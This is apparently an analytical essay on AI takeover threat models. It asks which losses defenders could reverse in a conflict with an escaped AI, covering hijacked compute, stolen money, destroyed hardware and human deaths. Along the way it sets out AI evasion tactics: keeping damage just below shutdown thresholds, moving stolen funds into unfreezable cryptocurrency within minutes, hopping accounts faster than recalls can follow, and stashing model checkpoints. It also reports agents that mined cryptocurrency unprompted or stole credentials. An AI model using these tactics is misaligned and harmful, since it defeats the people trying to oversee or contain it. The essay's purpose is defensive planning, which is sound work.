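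Some machines are dangerous to retake even when defenders know exactly where the AI is. If it runs on computers that control a hospital's equipment or a city's water supply, turning them off could kill people. If defenders were unwilling to take that risk, the AI could keep the computers without having to block a shutdown.

Gruetzemacher proposes that defenders use a containment measure once the incident has done about as much damage as the measure would. This rule keeps them from shutting down a power grid over a minor break-in. But an AI that understood the rule could keep its visible damage just below the threshold while it gathered more machines. Defenders would do better to compare the damage a shutdown would cause with the damage the AI is likely to do if left alone, although that is much harder to estimate.

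Every machine has an off switch, but if defenders won't accept the harm from a shutdown until the conflict is over, the AI's gain in compute is irreversible for the purposes of that conflict. Preparation can change this. Gruetzemacher argues for making food, medicine and power supplies more resilient, partly because leaders are more likely to order a shutdown that people can survive. If a hospital can run for a week on paper records and isolated equipment, the danger to its patients is much less of a reason to leave the AI's computers on.

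### What the AI keeps afterwards

When defenders retake a machine, they don't recover the work it did for the AI. Botnet operators have long made money from other people's computers. Vumetric's *European Authorities Disrupt Emotet* (2021) quotes Britain's National Crime Agency, which found that Emotet's operators had moved $10.5 million through one virtual currency platform in two years and had spent almost $500,000 on infrastructure. Not all of the $10.5 million was necessarily profit, but returning the victims' computers didn't recover any of it.

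An AI could store computing power as money. Suppose it hijacks 1,000 chips and uses them for paid work that earns $2 per chip per hour. If the defenders take the chips back after 30 days, the AI still has the $1.44 million it earned. If renting a similar chip also costs $2 an hour, that is enough to rent 1,000 chips for another 30 days as an ordinary customer.

Research can last longer than money because the AI can use the same finding repeatedly. If the AI spent those 30 days looking for software flaws, it could exploit each one until somebody found and fixed it. If it discovered a better way to train models, it could apply the method to any chips it got later.

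The AI could also use the chips to train a new model. If defenders retake them halfway through, the training stops. But developers routinely save partly trained models so that they can resume after a fault, and an AI could do the same. If it had sent the latest saved version elsewhere, it could resume training once it had new chips, and would lose only the work done since that save.

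## Can money moved by an AI be recovered?

Most money is an entry in a record, such as a bank's list of what it owes each customer. Whoever keeps the record can usually change the entry back. That makes stolen money easier to recover than a copied file, as long as the record-keeper learns of the theft in time and agrees to act.

### Why some payments are final

A payment is final once nobody can undo it without help from the recipient's side. Card payments take months to become final because the rules shared by cardholders' banks and shops' banks typically let a cardholder dispute a charge for about four months. If the dispute succeeds, the shop's bank must return the money and then collects it from the shop.

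Wire transfers have no such rule. Once the receiving bank has credited its customer, the sender's bank can only ask for the money back, in a message called a recall. The receiving bank may first want a letter of indemnity, which is a promise to cover its costs in case its own customer sues it for returning the money wrongly. The FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process* advises victims to request the recall and the letter as soon as they recognise the fraud. Instant transfers work in much the same way but arrive within seconds, leaving almost no time to stop one on the way.

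Cryptocurrency has no bank in the middle. Thousands of computers keep copies of a shared ledger, called a blockchain, and they accept any transfer that carries the right secret key's signature, even if a thief made it. Reversing a transfer isn't part of the system, but three groups can sometimes intervene:

- The issuer of a token can freeze it. This applies mainly to stablecoins, tokens that a company promises to exchange for ordinary money. *Stablecoin Issuer Freeze Risk* (2026) explains that the two largest issuers, Tether and Circle, can both blacklist an address, and that Tether's terms let it freeze tokens whenever it thinks this prudent.
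- An exchange, where people trade cryptocurrencies, can refuse to pay out stolen coins that somebody deposits there.
- The people who run a blockchain's computers can agree to change the ledger, though they very rarely do.

Bitcoin and ether, the two largest cryptocurrencies, have no issuer that could freeze them. A thief who avoids exchanges that cooperate with the police can keep them indefinitely, unless the police get the secret key.

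### How quickly the chances fall

The FBI has a team that asks banks to freeze fraudulent transfers. In 2025 it handled 3,900 cases in which criminals had tried to take $1.16 billion, and banks froze $679 million (58%) of that, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). The rate was 74% in 2021. The 2025 rate was 61% for transfers within the United States and, by subtraction from the total, about 52% for transfers abroad.

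Money is more likely to be recovered in these cases because somebody reported them with usable bank details. The same FBI centre received reports of $20.9 billion in losses in 2025, and the frozen $679 million is about 3% of that.

Frozen money also doesn't always reach the victim. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime unit, runs a programme for transfers that have gone abroad. In the 2025 fiscal year, victims reported $362.6 million to it. Foreign authorities froze $182.2 million (50%) of that, and $95.5 million (26%) went back to victims, although more may be returned later.

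Nobody seems to have published an hour-by-hour recovery rate, but officials who work on recovery agree that the chance of success falls fast. FinCEN (2026) says it has the best chance of recovering money when victims report the transfer within 72 hours. ALTA's *Hit by Wire Transfer Fraud?* (2019) lists the same 72 hours as a condition for the FBI's international process, along with a minimum of $50,000. Matt O'Neill, a former US Secret Service official quoted in CertifID's *Wire transfer fraud recovery*, gives a much shorter limit, putting the success rate after 24 hours in the "low single digits". CertifID sells protection against wire fraud, so it has a reason to stress urgency, but a rapid decline is plausible because thieves are likely to move the money on quickly.

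Each further transfer makes the money harder to recover. Suppose a thief moves the money to a new bank every hour, and each bank takes three hours to answer a freeze request and reveal where the money went. Even if the first bank hears of the theft immediately, the money is in the fourth account by the time that bank answers. When the second bank answers, the money is in the seventh. The defenders fall two accounts further behind with every answer, and catch up only if the money stops moving or a bank along the way becomes suspicious.

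Thieves can also split the money among many accounts. The FBI notes that a single hijacked bank account can lead to 50 or more simultaneous transfers to different accounts at several banks. An AI could easily manage thousands of transfers, but getting enough accounts to receive them would be harder because banks check their customers' identities.

A thief who reuses an account risks having the money recalled. In March 2025 the FBI had an account frozen after a Missouri house buyer sent it more than $1.3 million. A month later, a city government in Oregon sent over $6 million to the same account. The receiving bank recognised the account and warned the sender's bank, which recalled the money.

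### What happened in five large thefts

In February 2016 hackers used Bangladesh Bank's own payment system to send 35 requests, totalling $951 million, to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which held the country's dollars. The New York bank carried out five, worth $101 million. A $20 million payment to Sri Lanka came back because a bank on the route queried a misspelt name. The other $81 million reached the Philippines. On 8 February Bangladesh Bank asked the receiving bank to stop the payments, but it was a public holiday in the Philippines. By the time staff dealt with the message the next day, a branch had paid out about $58 million. Much of the money disappeared into casinos.

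The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a program on the Ethereum blockchain. In June 2016 somebody exploited a flaw in it to take 3.6 million ether, then worth about $50 million. The fund's rules stopped the thief from withdrawing the ether for several weeks. Ethereum's developers used the time to write an update that moved the ether to where investors could reclaim it, and most of the network installed the update. Some people refused on principle and kept the old ledger running as a separate currency, Ethereum Classic, in which the thief still had the coins.

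Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to much of the eastern United States, paid a ransom of 75 bitcoin in May 2021 after criminals locked its computers. A month later the FBI seized 63.7 of them, because it had obtained the secret key to the wallet that held them. The price of bitcoin had fallen in the meantime, so although the FBI recovered 85% of the coins, they were worth only about half of what the company had paid in dollar terms.

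In February 2025, thieves altered the software that staff at the exchange Bybit used to approve transfers, so that a routine-looking transaction sent them about $1.5 billion, mostly in ether. They restored the original code almost immediately to delay detection, according to Ward in *Kim Jong Un's cyber bandits pull off £1.1bn crypto mega-heist*. Digital Money Box's *T3 Financial Crimes Unit Freezes $9 Million Linked to Bybit Hack* (2025) reported that a task force that included Tether froze close to $9 million. Two months after the theft, Bybit's chief executive said that just under 4% of the stolen funds had been frozen in total.

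The largest theft of 2026, and the largest ever in cryptocurrency, was from the exchange Binance on 29 October. American investigators attribute both this theft and the Bybit theft to North Korea.

| Theft | Taken | Recovered | Time | Means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh Bank, 2016 | $101 million | About $35 million | Days for $20 million; nine months for $15 million | A bank queried one payment; a casino operator gave up part of the rest |
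| The DAO, 2016 | 3.6 million ether | All of it, on the main ledger | 33 days | A change to Ethereum's ledger |
| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | 75 bitcoin | 63.7 bitcoin | 30 days | The FBI had the wallet's key |
| Bybit, 2025 | About $1.5 billion | Just under 4% frozen | Two months | Freezes by issuers and other companies |
| Binance, 2026 | About $6.4 billion | About $2.85 billion frozen | First freezes in about an hour | Freezes, mostly by stablecoin issuers |

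The Binance theft shows that recovery depends heavily on what kind of money the thief takes, because stablecoin issuers can still freeze their tokens after a theft. According to Crypto Valley Journal's *Inside the Binance hack*, the first coins left at 20:05 UTC, and the main phase was over about 20 minutes later. A security researcher, Taylor Monahan, contacted the stablecoin issuer Tether at 20:38, after most of the money had gone. Tether began freezing tokens within half an hour, and by 21:25 it and Circle, another issuer, had announced freezes of more than $2.3 billion, according to The Straits Times' *Over sleepless nights, Binance fought to contain hack*.

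CNA's *Gone in 20 minutes* cites an estimate by the analysis firm TRM Labs that about $2.4 billion in bitcoin and ether was beyond reach. Some of the thieves had also got around the freeze by using stolen tokens as collateral to borrow ether, which nobody can freeze. The lender was left holding tokens that an issuer might freeze.

Defenders froze about 44% of the money taken from Binance, compared with under 4% of the money taken from Bybit. A faster response may explain some of the difference, but most of it is probably because about half of the money taken from Binance was in stablecoins. An AI that understood this would take bitcoin and ether first, or swap its stablecoins within minutes. But it would need enough buyers to swap billions that quickly, and large sales would lower the price it got.

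Recovering stolen coins by changing the ledger has become harder since 2016, because thieves can now move coins between blockchains, and the operators of one can't change another. After attackers took $75 million from the lending service Tectonic in August 2026, about $6 million was already on Ethereum, where a rollback of the original blockchain couldn't recover it, according to TRM Labs' *Number of Price-Manipulation Attacks Hits All-Time High*.

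Thieves sometimes give the money back. The hackers who took $610 million from Poly Network in 2021 returned nearly all of it, according to Khaleej Times' *Binance hack 2026* (2026). Defenders shouldn't count on an AI to do the same, because it wouldn't fear prison and might have no use for a reward.

### Can an AI get money without human help?

AI is already involved in a lot of theft, but people seem to direct nearly all of it. In 2025, the FBI received complaints involving AI with losses totaling $893 million. The Binance thieves got in partly by compromising the company's own AI tools. Within a week they had spread the proceeds over more than 20,000 wallets on 16 blockchains. The analysis firm Elliptic, quoted in The Block's *Elliptic says Binance hackers swapped stolen tokens for $124M in bitcoin* (2026), found that the laundering was clearly automated but saw no sign of an AI agent making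 decisions.

Controlled tests give more direct evidence about what agents can do alone. In December 2025 Anthropic published a test of AI agents on smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency. The test used simulated copies of blockchains, so no real money moved. On contracts that people had attacked after the models' training data ended, the agents worked out attacks worth $4.6 million in total. The agents then searched 2,849 newer contracts with no known flaws. GPT-5 found two flaws worth $3,694, and its search cost $3,476, leaving a profit of $218. But GPT-5 is now well behind the best current models, and an AI running on stolen machines wouldn't have paid for the search.

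An AI could also earn money honestly. In spring 2025 Anthropic let a Claude model run a small shop in its office for about a month. The shop lost money, partly because Claude sold metal cubes for less than they had cost. A later version did better. Around the end of 2025, a team connected with the Chinese company Alibaba reported that an agent in training had started mining cryptocurrency on the team's chips without being told to.

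North Korea's remote workers may be the best guide to what a more capable AI could earn. According to the FBI, North Korea has sent thousands of people abroad to get computing jobs with American and other companies under false pretences, and some have also used their access to steal data. An AI could do much of the same work, and one copy could hold many jobs. It would still need people or stolen identities to pass interviews and open bank accounts, and each of these steps would give defenders a chance to detect it. Cryptocurrency can remove the need for a bank account, because anyone with a secret key can receive it.

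No public case shows an AI stealing a large sum entirely on its own initiative. There is much stronger evidence that AIs have the individual skills such a theft would require. The agents that broke into Hugging Face stole working credentials for cloud accounts and databases, and an agent that can do that could probably steal payment credentials too.

Wages that an AI earned by posing as a person would be harder to recover than stolen money. A theft victim complains, which starts the recalls and freezes. An employer who receives good work has no reason to complain, so perhaps nobody will look for the money until someone discovers the deception.

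### Victims can recover while the thief stays rich

Binance promised to cover its customers' losses from a reserve fund and its own resources. It had restored 90% of the missing tokens two days after the theft and virtually all of them within about a week. By then, most of the loss had passed from the customers to Binance's owners, but about $3.1 billion was still at addresses linked to the attack.

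Britain has made something similar compulsory. Since October 2024, its banks have had to reimburse most people whom fraudsters trick into sending an instant transfer. Reimbursement is capped at £85,000, with the sending and receiving banks each paying half. The rule gives banks a good reason to stop suspicious payments, but it doesn't recover money that a fraudster has already moved on.

A central bank can go further, because it can create new money. Suppose an AI stole $10 billion from American banks and the Federal Reserve replaced it. The United States has more than $22 trillion in cash and bank deposits, so this would increase the total by less than 0.05%, and prices would hardly change. The theft itself destroys no food, cars or houses, but the defenders as a group become poorer when the AI spends the money, because it then gets machines, goods and labour that somebody else would have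 used.

Freezing stolen money makes it useless to the thief but doesn't return it to the victim. Two weeks after the Binance theft, US authorities had court permission to seize or restrain more than $1.2 billion of the frozen funds. A judge would normally then decide who has a valid claim to the money, according to the Associated Press' *FBI says US has seized $1.2 billion worth of cryptocurrency* (2026). That may take a long time, but in a conflict with an AI the delay would matter less than the freeze, since the AI couldn't spend the money in the meantime.

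Recovery is simpler with stablecoins. Tether, for example, can destroy frozen tokens and issue the same number to the victim.

Stolen cryptocurrency is hard to spend, even if it hasn't been frozen. Elliptic estimated that the Binance thieves had turned only a negligible amount into ordinary money after a week. Bernardo Brites, who runs a stablecoin payments company, told CNA that thieves can launder much of their haul only in the first few hours, and that the marked funds then usually sit for years. This is encouraging for defenders in a short conflict. But North Korea needs ordinary money for many purposes, while an AI could spend cryptocurrency directly with anyone willing to accept it, including some companies that rent out servers.

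### What the AI could buy before anyone noticed

An AI could spend stolen money only if somebody would sell to it. Once defenders knew that it was spending stolen funds, governments could order banks to block its accounts and forbid companies to deal with it. Large purchases would be especially difficult. A builder of data centres, for example, would want to know who was paying, and construction would take long enough for the police to investigate this too.

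North Korea's record suggests that some purchases would get past such a blockade. The country is under some of the strictest sanctions in the world, yet the US Department of Justice has charged a North Korean banker, Sim, with conspiring with cryptocurrency traders to buy goods for its government with stolen funds. An AI could also use a front company or a hired person to buy from sellers who refuse to deal with it, without their knowledge.

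An AI might not need much money. At $2 per chip per hour, renting the 1,400 chips that could train a successor in four months would cost about $8.2 million, less than 0.3% of what the Binance thieves still held after a week. Once the AI had more than a few tens of millions of dollars, finding sellers might be harder than paying them.

The most dangerous purchases are therefore those the AI completes before anyone notices the theft. Suppose an AI takes $10 million from a company's account at six on Friday evening, and the company discovers this at nine on Monday morning. The AI has had 63 hours to spend the money. Whatever is still in a bank account may be recoverable, but for the rest, recovery time depends on what the AI bought. Defenders can quickly close a cloud account once they identify it, but they may need much longer to find hardware in a rented warehouse or to fix a software flaw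 whose details the AI bought from a criminal. If the AI paid somebody to carry a hard drive with its weights across a border, cancelling the payment won't recover the drive.

Reversing the payment may not help even when it is possible. If the AI paid with a stolen card, the cardholder gets the money back from the shop, and the AI keeps the goods. If it paid by bank transfer, a seller who suspected nothing can often legally keep the money, because commerce would be difficult if shops had to investigate where every payment came from.

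Defenders can shorten the 63 hours or limit what the AI can do in them. A bank could hold unusually large transfers to new recipients until the next working day, much as The DAO's rules held the stolen ether for several weeks. Companies that sell dangerous or scarce things, such as large amounts of computing power, could delay delivery to customers they don't know. Either delay would annoy many honest customers and would miss an AI that had spent a year earning money and building a good payment record under a false name.

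## How long does it take to replace destroyed hardware?

If an AI destroys a machine, the owner can only replace it, which means waiting for somebody to find or build a new one, deliver it and install it. The wait is short if there are spares in a warehouse, or if many companies make the equipment with ordinary tools and can send it by ordinary lorry. The wait is longest if the factories that make the equipment depend on what the attack destroyed.

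| Hardware | Usual recovery time | What takes longest |
|---|---|---|
| Office computers and servers | Days to weeks | Reinstalling software and restoring data |
| Undersea cables | Two weeks to two months | Waiting for a ship and permits |
| Large power transformers | Two to four years | Waiting for a factory to build one |
| Advanced chip factories | Three years or more | Construction, and getting machines that few companies make |

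These times apply to ordinary losses. An attack that destroyed many machines of the same kind at once would use up the spares and leave owners competing for whatever the factories could make.

### Office computers and servers

In June 2017, NotPetya disabled the computers of the Danish shipping company Maersk. According to ITPro's *Maersk rebuilt hefty IT infrastructure a mere 10 days after NotPetya attack*, its chairman said staff reinstalled 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications in ten days. CIO Dive adds that he thought this would normally take six months, and that Maersk handled 20% less cargo in the meantime.

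The chairman's figure of ten days may be too low. Deloitte's *Delivering sustainable transformation* says that rebuilding all of Maersk's technology took five weeks, with help from more than 130 Deloitte staff. The chairman may have counted only the time until the most important systems worked again.

NotPetya scrambled the data on Maersk's disks but left the machines intact, so the speed of the recovery depended mostly on getting the data back. Business Knowledge's *Maersk’s NotPetya Meltdown* describes how Maersk restored its domain controllers, the servers that record a company's users and what each may do, from one uninfected domain controller in Ghana. A power cut had reportedly taken it offline before NotPetya reached it. An AI planning a similar attack would look for the last good copy first, so defenders need at least one copy that is always disconnected.

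Shamoon, a program that wipes disks, hit the Saudi oil company Aramco on 15 August 2012. Al Defaiya's *Cyber Attack Damaged 30,000 Saudi Aramco Computers* (2012) reports that Aramco restored its main internal network within 12 days and that oil production continued because it ran on separate networks. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Compromise of Saudi Aramco and RasGas* puts the number of damaged computers at about 35,000.

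Office work was disrupted more. CNN's *The inside story of the biggest hack in history* (2015) describes employees typing reports on typewriters and faxing contracts one page at a time. Aramco couldn't process sales to domestic tank trucks, and after 17 days it began giving them oil free. Dark Reading's *Inside The Aftermath Of The Saudi Aramco Breach* says the company needed five months to come fully back online.

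Aramco could have reused the wiped drives, but sorting through them would have been slow. Instead, it flew staff to factories in Southeast Asia and bought 50,000 new ones. Chris Kubecka, a consultant who worked on the recovery, told Dark Reading that the purchase raised prices for everyone else until January 2013. That seems doubtful, because manufacturers shipped more than half a billion hard drives in 2012, and 50,000 was less than an hour's output. Floods in Thailand had already pushed prices up the year before. Ordinary computers are quick to replace largely because the market is so big. Servers for running AI models would probably take longer, since few companies can make the chips and customers order them well in advance.

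### Undersea cables

Undersea cables carry over 99% of data traffic between continents. To repair one, a ship hauls up the broken ends, splices in a new piece and lowers the cable back to the seabed. The *Report of the Working Groups* (2026) from ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, gives typical times for each step. Locating the fault takes one to three days, preparing a ship three to five, sailing to the fault two to five, and splicing one to three. With the remaining steps, an uncomplicated repair takes one to three weeks.

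Subsea cable repairs take an average of 15 days in the North Atlantic and 30 or more in the Asia-Pacific region, according to *Strengthening Subsea Cable Resilience Through Protection and Restoration* (Panayamadam, 2026). The slowest repair on record took 947 days, entirely because of regulatory delays.

The wait for work to begin makes up a growing part of the total time. ITU reports that the average wait rose from under 20 days in 2012 to over 50 in 2024. A few very long delays probably account for much of this, since Fastest Fibre (2026) gives a median wait of only eight days.

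The Indigo-West cable between Perth and Singapore failed on 3 December 2025. GSL's *Indigo-West Submarine Cable System Fault (Perth to Singapore)* (2025) reported two days later that no repair ship was available until mid-January and that Indonesian permits would take about 45 days. The company scheduled the repair for 23 to 30 January, so it would finish 58 days after the fault, and only about a week of that time would be spent working at the site.

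In an emergency, governments could waive the permits, but they couldn't quickly produce more ships. Africa has one permanently dedicated repair ship, based in Cape Town, and it needs more than ten days to reach the north of the continent. If a ship takes 15 days per repair, including the journey, and an AI cuts ten cables at once, the last cable won't be fixed for 150 days. Sinking the ship would delay all ten repairs, so its loss would be disabling in the sense used earlier. TeleGeography's *It's Going to Take $3 Billion to Ensure Submarine Cable Repair Ships* (2025) projects that about two-thirds of cable repair ships will reach the end of their service lives by 2040.

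### Large power transformers

Power stations use large transformers to raise the voltage of electricity for long-distance transmission, and substations use others to lower it again. Manufacturers design each large transformer for a particular project and test it individually, according to CWIEME Berlin, an industry trade fair. A spare from one site may therefore not fit another. Small transformers for local networks are more alike and come off production lines in larger numbers, and their delivery times have fallen since 2023.

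Delivery times for large transformers have risen steeply. Wood Mackenzie's *Supply shortages and an inflexible market* reports an average of around 50 weeks in 2021 and 120 weeks in 2024. By the second quarter of 2025, the average was 128 weeks, or 144 for the type that power stations use, according to Power Magazine. In May 2026, pv magazine cited PwC analysts who put the wait for the largest units at up to four years.

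Most of this time is probably spent waiting in a queue. If customers could get a transformer in 50 weeks in 2021, building and delivering one must take less than a year. After an attack, a government could move damaged sites to the front of the queue, delaying orders for new power stations and data centres. Defenders could then replace a handful of transformers much faster than average. This wouldn't help much after a large attack, because factory capacity would limit how quickly transformers could be replaced.

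Suppose an AI destroys 100 large transformers. The defenders have 20 spares that fit, and factories can supply 30 replacements a year. If installation takes no time, the defenders finish after:

(100 − 20) ÷ 30 ≈ 2.7 years, or about two years and eight months

If the AI had destroyed only 20, the spares would have replaced all of them. If it had destroyed 60, the defenders would have needed 16 months. Destroying 100 instead of 60 doubles the recovery time, although the loss is only two-thirds larger, because the factories have to build 80 replacements instead of 40. Holding 40 spares instead of 20 would cut the recovery time for the larger attack to two years, and doubling the factories' output would cut it to 16 months.

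The example also assumes that the factories are safe and willing to sell. DistroForge, a site for equipment buyers, says that 80% of the American supply of power transformers comes from abroad. If 80% of the 30 transformers a year in the example were also imported, and the exporting countries kept theirs because the AI had attacked them too, the defenders would get only six a year. Replacing the destroyed transformers would then take more than 13 years, unless the defenders built new factories first.

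### Chip factories

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, began building its first factory in Arizona in 2021 and started mass production there in late 2024. Repairing a damaged factory can be much faster than building a new one. In March 2021, a fire at a Japanese factory of the chipmaker Renesas stopped production in one building. Other firms supplied machines and workers, and the company was back at full capacity in about three months.

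Replacing destroyed hardware would be harder if many factories burned at once. The most advanced chips require machines that print tiny patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes them. It ships roughly 50 a year. If an attack destroyed 100, replacing them would take ASML's entire output for about two years, and longer if the attack also damaged ASML or one of its specialised suppliers.

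The machines that make chips contain chips themselves, as do the power stations, cranes and lorries that a new factory needs. Even if every advanced chip factory were lost, defenders could still rebuild using chips from warehouses or less important equipment, but they would have to start with older and scarcer parts.

### What the bombed cities of Japan show

The best evidence for recovery from very heavy destruction comes from the Second World War. Bombing destroyed almost half the buildings and two-thirds of the productive capacity in 66 Japanese cities. *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (Davis and Weinstein, 2002) examines whether the damage permanently changed the cities' relative sizes.

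*Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (Davis and Weinstein, 2002) compared the growth of 303 Japanese cities from 1940 to 1947 with their growth from 1947 to 1960, using deaths and destroyed buildings to isolate the effect of the bombing. A coefficient of 0 linking the two growth rates would have meant the losses were permanent, and −1 would have meant full recovery. The estimate was −1.05, so the typical city had regained its former share of Japan's population within about 15 years. When the paper accounted for each city's prewar growth, it found that recovery was about three-quarters complete in 1960 and complete by 1965. Even Hiroshima and Nagasaki returned to their earlier growth paths. *The Economic Dynamics of City Structure* (Takeda and Yamagishi, 2024) found that Hiroshima's layout recovered within five years, though its model also allows for a different outcome.

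This is encouraging about the very long run, but it shows little about a loss of hardware everywhere at once. Davis and Weinstein measured each city's share of the population. If bombs had destroyed half of every city and half the people in each had left, those shares would not have changed, and the damage would not have appeared in their data. About 80% of the cities in the study were virtually untouched, so they could supply materials and shelter refugees. The bombing also stopped in 1945, whereas an AI could attack replacements as they arrived.

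### How long did Stuxnet delay Iran?

Replacing a machine can take much less or much more time than restoring the project it belonged to. Stuxnet is the best-known example, and experts still disagree about it.

Iran was enriching uranium at Natanz with centrifuges, tubes that spin extremely fast. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) describes how the Stuxnet program could break them. It could speed up the motors for 15 minutes, to near the point where the tubes fly apart, then wait about 27 days and slow the motors down for 50 minutes. Meanwhile, it switched off the warnings that would have alerted the operators.

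In late 2009 or early 2010, Iran removed and replaced about 1,000 (12%) of its 8,692 installed centrifuges. Albright and colleagues thought Stuxnet was a likely cause but couldn't confirm it. Up to 10% of these centrifuges failed in a normal year, so the plant's designers had made them quick to replace. Iran's output of enriched uranium rose during the same months, although it stayed far below what the machines should have produced.

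Estimates of the delay range from several years to less than nothing:

- The security company Kaspersky suggested five years or more, as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran’s nuclear program?*
- Internal US government estimates gave 18 months to two years, according to the New York Times report reproduced in the Atlantic Council's *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran*. Some experts inside and outside the government doubted this.
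- Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, found the evidence of damage inconclusive and argued that Stuxnet may even have helped Iran.

The rise in output makes the five-year figure hard to believe, but counting only broken centrifuges understates the effect. David Sanger, who wrote the New York Times report, said in WGBH's *Obama's Secret Wars Against America's Threats* (2012) that Iran fired people and took working centrifuges offline while it tried to find out what was wrong. He said nobody will ever know whether Iran would otherwise have built better ones. If an AI hid the cause of a breakdown, defenders could similarly lose more time than the repair takes, because they would hesitate to install new machines that might break in the same way.

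Arquilla notes in *An Ounce of (Virtual) Prevention?* that Iran quadrupled its number of centrifuges after the Stuxnet attack. He still credits the attack with gaining some time for the negotiations that led to a diplomatic agreement.

### What a delay is worth

Destroying hardware doesn't give the AI anything to keep, so the benefit to the AI depends on what it can do before the defenders recover. Arquilla gives an example from the Napoleonic Wars. In 1801 the British navy destroyed much of the Danish fleet at Copenhagen because Britain feared that Denmark would use it against British interests. By 1807 the Danes had rebuilt the fleet, and Britain had to attack again. This time the British took the surviving ships home and emptied the dockyards of the supplies needed to build more. An AI could likewise prolong a shortage of transformers by destroying the spares and the factories that make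 them.

If destroyed hardware takes two years to replace and the conflict ends sooner, the loss is effectively permanent. The delay can also have permanent effects in a longer conflict. If an AI destroyed enough data centres to stop everyone from training new models for two years, an escaped copy of a leading model could stay ahead for more than two years, instead of three to ten months. Rebuilding the data centres would not restore the lead the defenders would otherwise have had.

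But defenders don't always need to replace everything. In the transformer example, they have replaced 50 of the 100 after one year. If those are enough to keep hospitals, water pumps and the most important factories running, the recovery time that matters is one year rather than two years and eight months. Defenders can shorten it further by deciding in advance which sites to repair first.

Destruction can also hurt the AI. If the AI wrecks the power grid, its own data centres stop once their generators run out of fuel. If it wrecks the chip factories, it can't replace chips that wear out. Meta reported in 2024 that faults in chips or their memory interrupted the training of a Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips about 220 times in 54 days. If each fault had permanently disabled one chip, about 9% would have failed in a year, and half in roughly seven years. Many such faults can be fixed, but often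 only by someone who can reach the machine. An AI could therefore survive two years without new chips fairly easily, but it couldn't last for decades without technicians or robots that can do their work.

An AI that still depends on human industry has a reason to attack narrowly. Destroying its developer's data centres would do it little harm if it was already running elsewhere, and would remove the defenders' best means of building a better model. Destroying the whole grid would make sense only if the AI had its own electricity supply.

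Defenders can destroy hardware too, and they may gain more from the delay. An AI can't openly order new servers from a manufacturer, so it might need longer to replace a data centre than its developer would. But destroying a hijacked data centre also deprives its owner, who is on the defenders' side, of the machines. Cutting the power has the same immediate effect and does no lasting damage, so destruction is mainly useful where defenders can't keep the power off, such as in a country that protects the AI.

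People who destroy a misaligned AI's hardware once might not be able to do it again. Arquilla describes advanced cyberattacks as partly "wasting assets", because the victim fixes the weaknesses they exploited and becomes more careful. Iran responded to the loss of 1,000 centrifuges by installing thousands more, and an AI that lost one large data centre would probably spread its next chips over many smaller sites.

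## What do human deaths change in a conflict with an AI?

Death is the clearest irreversible loss in a conflict with an AI. Nobody can bring back or replace a dead person, and killing someone gives the AI no asset that defenders could make worthless. Court-ordered compensation may pay for a child's schooling, but it can't replace the child's parent. Governments do put a monetary value on preventing deaths when they plan safety measures, and the US Department of Transportation uses roughly $13 million per death prevented. That figure is based on what people will pay to slightly reduce small risks, so it doesn't mean that $13 million makes up for a death.

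In Sunstein's terms, every death is a loss without a substitute, whether the victim is a general, an engineer or a retired cook. How a death affects the defenders' ability to resist is a separate question from how much the person's life was worth.

### People in key posts

A successor can take over within hours of a death. Lyndon Johnson took the oath of office less than two hours after doctors declared John F. Kennedy dead in 1963. Companies can also prepare for deaths by naming deputies with the same legal powers and passwords as the person they would replace.

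Deputies help less if the event that removes the person they stand in for can remove them too. If three people can each order the shutdown of a data centre, and each is out of reach 10% of the time for unrelated reasons, all three are out of reach only 0.1% of the time. If they always travel together, and so are out of reach at the same times, that rises to 10%.

An air crash in April 2010 killed Poland's president, the head of its central bank and the commanders of its armed forces. The speaker of parliament became acting president the same day, deputies took over the other posts, and voters chose a new president within three months. But Poland was at peace, and nobody was trying to exploit the vacancies.

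It is hard to tell from history alone whether leaders' deaths change what their countries do, because assassins tend to strike in times of crisis, when much is changing anyway. In *Hit or Miss?*, Jones and Olken (2007) got around this by comparing leaders whom assassins killed with leaders who survived an attempt. They found 298 attempts on national leaders between 1875 and 2004, and concentrated on the 251 in which the attacker used the weapon. Of those leaders, 59 died. Whether an attack succeeds is largely luck. Hitler escaped a bomb in a Munich beer hall in 1939 because bad weather stopped him from flying, so he left early to catch a train. If he had stayed 13 minutes longer, the bomb would probably have killed him. The countries in the two groups were also similar beforehand on seven of the eight characteristics that Jones and Olken checked.

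After an autocrat was assassinated, a country was 13 percentage points more likely to become a democracy within a year than after a failed attempt. Later changes of leader were also 19 points more likely to follow the law. The deaths of democratic leaders had no detectable effect on institutions, probably because legislatures, courts and elections limit what any one leader can change.

The results for war are weaker. A leader's death made small wars already under way more likely to intensify and may have hastened the end of large ones, but it did not affect whether new wars began.

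An AI that killed one elected leader would therefore probably gain little in the long run. But the study compares the year before an attempt with the year after, so it doesn't measure how much confusion there was on the first day, which might be all the time a fast AI needs.

### People with rare skills

Unlike a president's powers, a scientist's knowledge can't pass immediately to a successor. Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, compared the loss of people with the loss of equipment in German science. The Nazi government dismissed many scientists, and Allied bombing later destroyed university buildings.

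| Loss | Fall in scientific output in the short run | In the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of human capital (scientists) | 0.2 standard deviations | The fall persisted |
| 10% of physical capital (such as buildings) | 0.05 standard deviations | The fall did not persist |

The same percentage loss did four times as much harm to output when it fell on people, and the harm lasted. Losing the best scientists did the most harm, because they attract other good ones.

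Many of the dismissed scientists, however, went on working in Britain or the United States, so other countries gained some of what Germany lost. If those scientists had died, everyone would have lost their knowledge. On the other hand, some research now depends on equipment that takes years to rebuild, such as the machines in a chip factory, so destroying a modern laboratory might do more lasting harm than bombing did in the 1940s.

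Some of the most important knowledge is held by workers and isn't in any textbook. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with Ajeya Cotra of METR, the journalist Timothy B. Lee says he thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but left the machines and manuals behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Thousands of workers in Taiwan each know things like which settings keep a particular machine from going wrong.

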